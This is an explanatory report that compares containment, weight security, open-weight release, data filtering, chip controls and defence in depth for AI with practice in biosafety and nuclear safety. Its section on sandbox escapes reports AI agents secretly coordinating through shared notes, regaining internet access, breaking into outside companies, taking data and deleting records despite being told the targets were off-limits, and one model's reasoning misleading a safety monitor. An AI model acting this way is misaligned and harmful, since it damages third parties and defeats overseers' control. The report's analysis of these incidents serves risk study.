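Canada also requires reports. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counts 40 incidents in which staff were exposed, or 3.8 for every 100 licences, with two suspected infections. Experience offers limited protection, as *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the people in nine infection incidents were well educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Six of the nine involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which seldom threaten anyone outside the building.

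The true numbers are probably higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the lists rely on self-reported cases. Even when a laboratory does report an infection, the cause often remains unknown, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. The worker may have been infected elsewhere, and a laboratory that fears losing its licence has little reason to prove that the infection happened on its premises.

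Escapes can be rare at each laboratory but frequent across a country. The United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008. If each had one escape every 1,000 years, the country would average more than one a year. Biosafety levels set the precautions for each laboratory but don't limit the number of laboratories.

### Keeping others from taking the weights

Containment has two uses in AI: keeping thieves from getting a model's weights, and keeping a model under test from reaching the outside world.

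Protection of AI model weights from theft is usually rated on RAND's five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines each level by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
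| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The few most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A biosafety level depends on the hazard and the work being done with it, but a security level is defined by who might try to steal the model. A developer therefore needs to ask who would want the model badly enough to spend that much to steal it. As models become more useful to armies and intelligence agencies, the likely thieves will be those further down the table, even if the developer's defences stay the same.

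The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to the summary in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report. Locks on the data centre protect against only some of these attacks, because a thief could also bribe an employee or break into a computer with permission to read the weights. The obvious defence is to keep fewer copies and give fewer people and machines access to them. This slows research, because researchers need access most. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

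The same speaker points out that developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, so outsiders can only estimate it. No developer is likely to have reached SL5 in 2026. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that reaching it would require help from governments, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. Anthropic said in 2025 that the security standard for its most capable models at the time did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company, which would put that standard below SL4. In November 2026 OpenAI was preparing to have researchers from another firm, Cathedral, attack its defences with OpenAI's own models. That should reveal weaknesses, but it won't show outsiders which attackers OpenAI can stop.

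Even perfect security for the weights would leave much of what a rival wants unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the know-how behind a model, which exists in documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation. A rival with that knowledge and enough chips could train a similar model without stealing the weights.

### Keeping a model inside its test

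Developers test AI agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to have no route to outside systems. In 2026, agents from several companies reached outside systems anyway.

OpenAI's agents did the most damage. Each agent's task was to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, during training, when an agent left a note for others in a software service that the sandboxes shared. Two weeks later an agent used that service to reach the internet. In early July the agents overloaded the service, and engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and their internet access.

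Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July. Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own systems and announced it on 16 July. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other outside services.

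Most of the agents already had the hidden answer when they attacked. They had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, and they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know how much they mattered. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports, so it left out the weeks in which OpenAI missed the first warnings.

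The break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The company later found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. In every case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

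| Claude model | Consequence | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
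| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as operational failures more than failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. It now thinks they read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. But Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed as intended, so a working boundary would have protected outsiders from a flaw in the models that nobody had yet found.

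Irregular had built the faulty test environment, and other customers had the same problem. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website through a similar error (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and an Irregular spokesperson said the cause was the one Anthropic had already disclosed (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Three competing developers had thus relied on the same contractor's set-up, and the same kind of error defeated containment for all of them.

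The problem extends beyond the largest developers. WorkOS, a software company, said in November that an agent had taken customer records from one of its internal tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). A security researcher had come forward to say that the agent had escaped from his tests. That explanation relies largely on his word.

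Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, compares the Hugging Face attack to an engineered virus turning up in the building next door, but the comparison fits the Irregular cases better. In those cases the testers, like the staff in Beijing, trusted a barrier nobody had properly checked, and checking every connection before the test would probably have been enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for holes and told each other what they found, which no virus can do. A boundary for such agents has to withstand attack from inside and needs more testing as the agents get better at hacking.

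Biosafety levels are set by the work as well as the biological agent, and this practice carries over well to AI. A model that translates documents with its usual safeguards on needs a weaker boundary than the same model hacking with those safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic did nearly the opposite of what this principle recommends, because they removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied mostly on the sandbox for containment.

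OpenAI has since tightened its rules based on a model's capability and activity. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. For models in the class of Astra, which is more capable, it also monitors all other tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such monitoring may still miss some cases. A similar monitor that Anthropic tried on its own incidents missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real.

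AI developers have one advantage over laboratories because their tests leave transcripts. A biologist can't replay a year of laboratory work to find out when a glove tore. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. But transcripts help only if the developer checks them. Anthropic began its search in late July, six months after its first incident, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

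### Releasing weights for good

After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It could do this because it controlled the copies. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control.

Most escaped pathogens are easier to recover from than a published model. Quarantine ended the Beijing outbreak, and slaughtering cattle ended the one at Pirbright. A file of weights doesn't die out, and like the smallpox vials in Maryland, a forgotten copy could turn up decades later in working order. If someone finds that a published model can help make a weapon, the developer can release a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one will keep it. Users can also remove a model's refusals by training it further on their own machines.

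Some control over use remains. The American agency NTIA points out that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take a model down have a better chance of working. Such demands can't stop someone running a small model on a home computer, and even a large model may be running in a country that ignores them.

Openness also has benefits. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the attack on itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. A hospital that runs its own model can also keep patients' data in-house.

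But a developer can't take back a dangerous model once it is published, while a safe model kept closed can still be published a year later, with the loss of a year's benefits. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a model is new and nobody yet knows what it can do. Waiting helps less if another developer is about to publish something similar. In August 2026 OpenAI said the cyber abilities of open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The same month, the American government told developers that its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, as The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports. Testing before release matters most for these models because they can't be withdrawn afterward.

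## Removing the physical means of harm

Published models and escaped viruses are very hard to recall, so it may be better to control what people need to make or use them. These physical constraints work even if nobody has identified the attacker and he doesn't fear prison. They are also commonly used against small harms, where the evidence on how well they work is much better than it is for nuclear weapons.

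### Cars that thieves cannot start

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 per cent. Each one cost about €50, and it took 34 of them to prevent one theft, at a total cost of about €1,700.

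The 40 per cent figure allows for displacement, where offenders switch to another target or method. In an earlier version of the study, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to compare cars built before and after the device became standard. Whether a car had one therefore depended mainly on its age, which they adjusted for, and much less on how careful its owner was. The device cut the risk of theft for cars that had it by about 72 per cent. But once protected cars were on sale, the risk for older, unprotected ones rose by about 26 per cent, although this figure is imprecise. The net reduction in that version was 46 to 50 per cent, somewhat above the published estimate.

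Displacement of this kind shrinks as owners scrap their old cars. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so thieves don't seem to have switched to motorcycles. About ten years after the device appeared, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the key. A professional gang can do this, but it takes more preparation and technical knowledge than a teenager who wants a joyride has.

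### Gas that no longer killed

Household gas in Britain used to contain poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed it in the 1960s and 1970s as they changed how they made gas and then switched to natural gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, the yearly number of suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693. That drop of 2,021 is nearly as large as the roughly 2,290 gas deaths of 1963, whereas the total would not have fallen if everyone had switched to another method.

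Some people may have switched to other methods. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell, gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes, but suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, give suicide figures for both gas and other methods in 11 places that removed the poison. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, though in Northern Ireland the rise could be due to chance.

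In the Netherlands, the overall suicide rate rose from about 66 to 86 per million people between 1962 and 1973. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had chosen another method, that would explain less than half of the increase in other methods, so something else must have been pushing Dutch suicides up. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons and concluded that changes in other methods followed existing trends and did not depend on how much harder the poison had become to get. All these studies compare a country before and after a change, so they can't rule out displacement completely.

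Removing a poison also seems to work better than licensing it. Britain began requiring a licence for a concentrated form of a highly toxic weedkiller in 1972, but suicides involving the weedkiller rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. South Korea banned the same weedkiller in 2012. Its pesticide suicides fell by 49 per cent between 2011 and 2013, and suicides by other methods also fell slightly. The countries and periods differ in many ways, but a licence still leaves the poison within reach of the licensed farmer and his family.

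The wider research varies in quality. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reviews and rated 12 as critically low in quality, but still found that pesticide bans and barriers at dangerous sites reduced suicides.

Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and people who find their intended method unavailable often do not look for another. A threat of punishment would hardly affect someone acting on such an impulse. A cult or government that has planned an attack for years is much more likely to look for a substitute, so studies of suicide are weak evidence about how well physical constraints work against determined attackers.

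### Nuclear material

Governments planned for years to get nuclear weapons, and some succeeded. Knowledge of how to build them spread quickly after 1945, yet only nine countries have them today. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, identifies highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor. A country needs an enrichment plant to process mined uranium and a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant are large and expensive, so governments and inspectors know what to look for.

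The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity. The quantities in the table come from the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, which reprints them from IAEA guidance. They apply to material that has not become highly radioactive through use in a reactor. The bottom row summarises what the 1980 treaty on protecting nuclear material requires for material stored during international shipment.

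| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | Never | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |
| Storage | As for Category II, plus vetted staff only and guards in close contact with armed or police support | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier, few entrances | An area with controlled access |

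The treaty has similar rules for transport, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), printed in full. Escorts must watch a Category I shipment constantly and stay in contact with forces that could respond to an attack. For more than 500 kg of natural uranium, the sender only has to give advance notice and get confirmation of arrival. A thief would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from half a tonne of natural uranium, but stealing a few kilograms of plutonium would get them past the hardest step.

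Export controls apply the same idea to equipment. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear items that a country could buy only if it accepted IAEA inspections. The exporters also began meeting as the London Club, later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to set common guidelines for sensitive sales. According to Asterisk, these controls worked fairly well even against the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

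Many officials had expected nuclear weapons to spread much further. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might get them within ten years. Only China and Israel had done so by 1973. After India's test the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the potential and the motive to build nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build them, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

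Scarce material does not explain all of this. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances protected them without it, sanctions added to the disadvantages, and a norm against having it grew stronger over time. Scarcity helped by making a weapons programme slow and visible enough for other countries to put pressure on the government before it finished. This works less well against a patient government. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so they can get very close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Basic inspections cover only what a country declares, and in the 1990s inspectors learned that Iraq, North Korea and Romania had all hidden nuclear work. About 140 countries have since accepted stricter inspections, but they did so voluntarily.

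### A weapon that must always work and never go off

Countries with nuclear weapons need to stop their own people from using them without permission. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step alone. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Designers can build the rule into launch equipment by placing two controls too far apart for one person to operate at the same time.

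Coded locks go further by making the weapon unusable to a crew without the code. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and were alarmed to find a single American sentry guarding nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe. The locks, called permissive action links, also protect against thieves and against an ally that might seize the weapons in a crisis.

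Every such safeguard adds a way for the weapon to fail when a president gives a genuine order. Military planners want a weapon that always works when ordered and never works otherwise, but these aims conflict. Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would misuse a weapon, and that each officer has a 1 per cent chance of being ill, dead or unwilling when a genuine order arrives.

| Who must act | Chance of misuse | Chance that a real order fails |
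|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two officers | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 50 |
| Any two of three officers | About 3 in 100 million | About 1 in 3,400 |

Requiring a second officer makes misuse far less likely but doubles the chance that a real order fails. Adding a third, with any two able to act, makes both misuse and failure less likely than with a single officer. The figures hold only if the officers decide independently. A persuasive commander could make misuse much more likely, and one bomb could kill all three officers.

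Countries have settled the conflict differently. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this to Congress. British missile submarines are widely reported to have no coded locks that depend on a message from London. A surprise attack could destroy London and everyone there who knew the code, so Britain instead requires several crew members to act together.

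Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon without authorization in the roughly 80 years that they have existed. That record is reassuring, but by the statistical rule that regulators apply to reactors, it can't rule out a rate as high as one unauthorized detonation every 27 years. It also doesn't show how much of the record is due to locks, careful staff or luck.

AI developers have borrowed some of these methods. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models in May 2025, the measures included requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit is a physical constraint that works because weights are large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief restricted to one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.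 The limit would not slow the theft of a hard drive containing the weights.

### Pathogens and the limits of guarding materials

Limits on material do much less to prevent biological weapons. Most dangerous pathogens exist in nature, a small sample can be grown into a large one, and ordinary medical laboratories use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. Smallpox is a partial exception, because it no longer circulates and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it. But guarding those stocks offers less protection than it did in 1980, because DNA synthesis is now another possible way to obtain the virus.

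Lack of skill has been a larger obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It also tried to spread anthrax in 1993, but it used a strain harmless to people, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. A government can't, however, lock up or count expertise the way it can plutonium. If an AI model can supply the missing expertise, that obstacle shrinks for everyone who can use the model.

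### Leaving knowledge out of a model

Refusals and classifiers are meant to stop a model from sharing dangerous knowledge it already has. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the huge collection of text before training. A fast filter usually picks out documents that contain certain terms, and a small AI model then checks those documents more closely to identify which to remove.

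*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small compared with the most advanced models. The researchers trained some models on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material that could help with biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about those topics but about as well as the others on unrelated ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

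The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received extra training to suppress it. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals with a little further training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A model with a search engine might therefore find the information its developer had filtered out, so filtering protects best when that information is also hard to find elsewhere.

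Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The company removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Even without filtering, the model had little dangerous knowledge, so the test can't show how well filtering would work on a model that scored 80 per cent.

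Filtering looks less durable in models that work with genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, left out viruses that infect animals and plants. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) reports that further training on viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability. The retrained model was still poor at recognising coronavirus variants that evade the immune system, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The experiment shows that someone with the right data can begin to undo the filtering, but not that the result would be useful for an attack.

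The method suits some dangers much better than others. A developer can leave out papers on a few pathogens and still have a good general model, but it can't do the same with hacking, because breaking into software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Removing a list of topics also wouldn't do much about loss of control, which can come from general abilities such as planning. Virologists would again lose the most, unless the developer trained a separate model for them.

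### Advanced chips

The closest AI counterpart to enriched uranium is the advanced computer chip. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and chips can be counted. Production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

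Robichaud makes the same comparison in Asterisk but adds that it is hard to tell whether computing power is being used for good or ill. Highly enriched uranium has few uses outside weapons, mainly in research reactors and ships, while the same chip can help design a drug or a cyberattack. A country that refuses to sell chips therefore also holds back hospitals and universities, and it gives the buyer a strong reason to develop its own chips.

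The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly based on the chips' performance. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later to cover them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a much broader system with different rules for different groups of countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

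Policy towards China then loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before its best, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. This cap limits China's share of the chips, but the number it can buy may grow every year as American sales grow.

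Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers also got around the controls to take between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low estimate is enough for a serious training run. The wide range also shows that officials count chips far less carefully than plutonium.

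### Checking where a chip is

A location check could reveal some smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d = v × t / 2

where d is the greatest possible distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network can delay a chip in the next building. To be sure that a chip is where its owner says, the operator needs servers fairly close to it.

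The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring some form of location check for exported advanced chips. Nvidia had developed location-checking software by December 2025, but installing it was optional. A voluntary check helps an honest data centre find stolen chips, but smugglers won't install it.

Even a compulsory check would have gaps. Someone who extracted the secret key could answer from a different machine in the right place. A disconnected chip would not answer, so the government would have to treat silence as suspicious and send an inspector. A chip's location also doesn't identify its user, because a company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. Data centres would need to check their largest customers to close that gap.

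### How the chip constraint erodes

The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon doesn't fall much from one year to the next. The computation needed to train a model with a given ability does, because researchers keep finding better designs, better training methods and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of k is

t = ln k / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a threefold fall each year, a tenfold reduction takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. With a sixfold fall, it takes about 1.3 years. The table applies this to a dangerous ability that at first takes 100,000 chips to train, keeping the type of chip and the length of training the same.

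| Chips needed for the same ability | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Now | Now |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A government can find a building with 100,000 chips but would struggle to find 100 chips in a warehouse. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation has the same problem, because models trained with less than that amount eventually match older models trained with more.

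The true rate is quite uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls 2.8-fold each year and tenfold in 2.2 years. Across the plausible range, a tenfold fall takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A sixfold yearly fall would be slightly faster than the fast end of that range. The study measured how well models predict text, so dangerous abilities may follow a different path. It also ended before developers began to rely heavily on training models to reason at length.

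*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion for small groups. Its experiments suggest that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For small models, the improvements from 2012 to 2023 produced less than a hundredfold gain, compared with about 22,000-fold in the earlier estimate. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold reduction takes 5.5 years. If this is right, the last rows of the table could take much longer to reach than the first.

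Other changes speed up the erosion. According to the research group Epoch AI, the same money buys roughly 30 per cent more computation each year as chips improve. If the computation needed for a given ability also falls threefold each year, the cost of that ability would fall tenfold in about 1.7 years. A developer can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China. It put the computing cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed attempts.

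A person can misuse a dangerous model without training one, since a few chips may be enough to run published or stolen weights. Open-weight models tend to follow the frontier with only a limited delay, so chip controls offer little protection against this kind of misuse.

Chip controls remain more useful where the danger depends on scale. A state that wants to run millions of AI agents needs many chips, however cheaply it trained the model. The controls can also help a country stay ahead of a rival, because the country with more chips benefits from the same improvements in efficiency. But a lead over a rival doesn't protect a country from a small group that uses a model to start an epidemic. That danger depends on how soon the ability becomes cheap, which chip controls can only delay. The delay is worth having if governments and companies use it to improve vaccines, screen DNA orders and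 repair vulnerable software.

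## Using several safeguards at once

Punishment, background checks, sealed laboratories and export limits have all failed at times. Where one failure could be disastrous, the usual remedy is to use several safeguards at once. How much this protects depends heavily on whether a single cause can defeat several of them together.

### Five levels at a reactor

According to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017), the IAEA first set out five levels of defence for reactors in 1988. The aims in the table follow a list in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and the last column gives typical examples.

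| Level | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Cautious design, sound materials, trained operators |
| 2 | Detect and control departures | Instruments, automatic power reduction |
| 3 | Prevent damage to the reactor core | Emergency shutdown and cooling |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of an accident | Containment building, filtered vents |
| 5 | Limit the harm from escaped radioactivity | Evacuation, iodine tablets |

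The levels work in sequence. Levels 1 to 3 make a serious accident less likely, and levels 4 and 5 limit the harm if one happens. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the reactor's condition cut back the emergency cooling. The first three levels had failed and about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. The IAEA's safety advisers apply the principle to failures of organisation and behaviour as well as equipment.

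The British psychologist James Reason popularised a similar picture of accidents in the 1990s. He compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from "active failures", such as an operator turning off the wrong pump. Others come from "latent conditions", such as a cut in the maintenance budget, which can go unnoticed for years. Latent conditions are especially dangerous because a single one can open holes in several slices.

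Reason's Swiss cheese model is more useful for explaining accidents than for predicting them. After any accident, an investigator can draw each safeguard as a slice with a hole where it failed, but the drawing doesn't show how often the holes will line up.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. All three will fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

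Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Each barrier also fails for its own reasons 0.09 of the time, and all three do so together 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007 of the time. The total is about 0.0107, or one in 93. For any number of barriers,

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

where P is the probability that all of them fail, p is the failure probability of each, n is the number of barriers and β is the share of failures with a common cause. The table keeps p at one in ten.

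| Barriers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 991 | 1 in 100 |

In the last column, the shared cause alone defeats all the barriers one time in 100, so adding barriers can't bring the failure rate below that. A fourth barrier only improves the rate from one in 93 to one in 99. Keeping three barriers and halving the shared failures would improve it to one in 171.

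The same limit applies to very reliable equipment. Two shutdown systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent, better than the strictest safety integrity level requires. If a tenth of their failures had a shared cause, they would fail together about once in 9,900 demands.

Engineers often assume that β is between 1 and 10 per cent for similar equipment. They seldom see enough joint failures to measure it, so a claim that several layers together are very reliable may depend mostly on somebody's judgement about β.

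### What makes barriers independent

A second copy of a device protects against random wear, but not against a mistake in the design. It may also not protect against an accident if both copies are in the same place. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, all with lines running through the tail. In 1989 the tail engine of one DC-10 burst, and the fragments cut lines in all three systems.

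Designers can put backups in different places, give them separate power supplies and use different technologies. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the power station's outside electricity and a tsunami then flooded most of its diesel generators. Three air-cooled generators survived, but two were useless because the water had ruined their distribution equipment. The third powered reactors 5 and 6, which survived, while reactors 1 to 3 melted down. Using a different kind of generator therefore helped only where the distribution equipment also stayed dry.

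Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to do the same job. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than expected by chance, partly because the programmers had made mistakes in handling the same difficult cases.

*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that fences, walls and sensors are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder until guards respond. If the guards don't come, a second fence only delays the intruder a few more minutes. An attacker can also look for this shared weakness.

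### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have serious accidents however many safeguards they had. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he singled out systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects (interactive complexity) and in which one failure leads quickly to the next (tight coupling), leaving operators little time to work out what is happening. A backup can make this worse, since each extra valve, sensor or alarm is another part that can interact with the rest.

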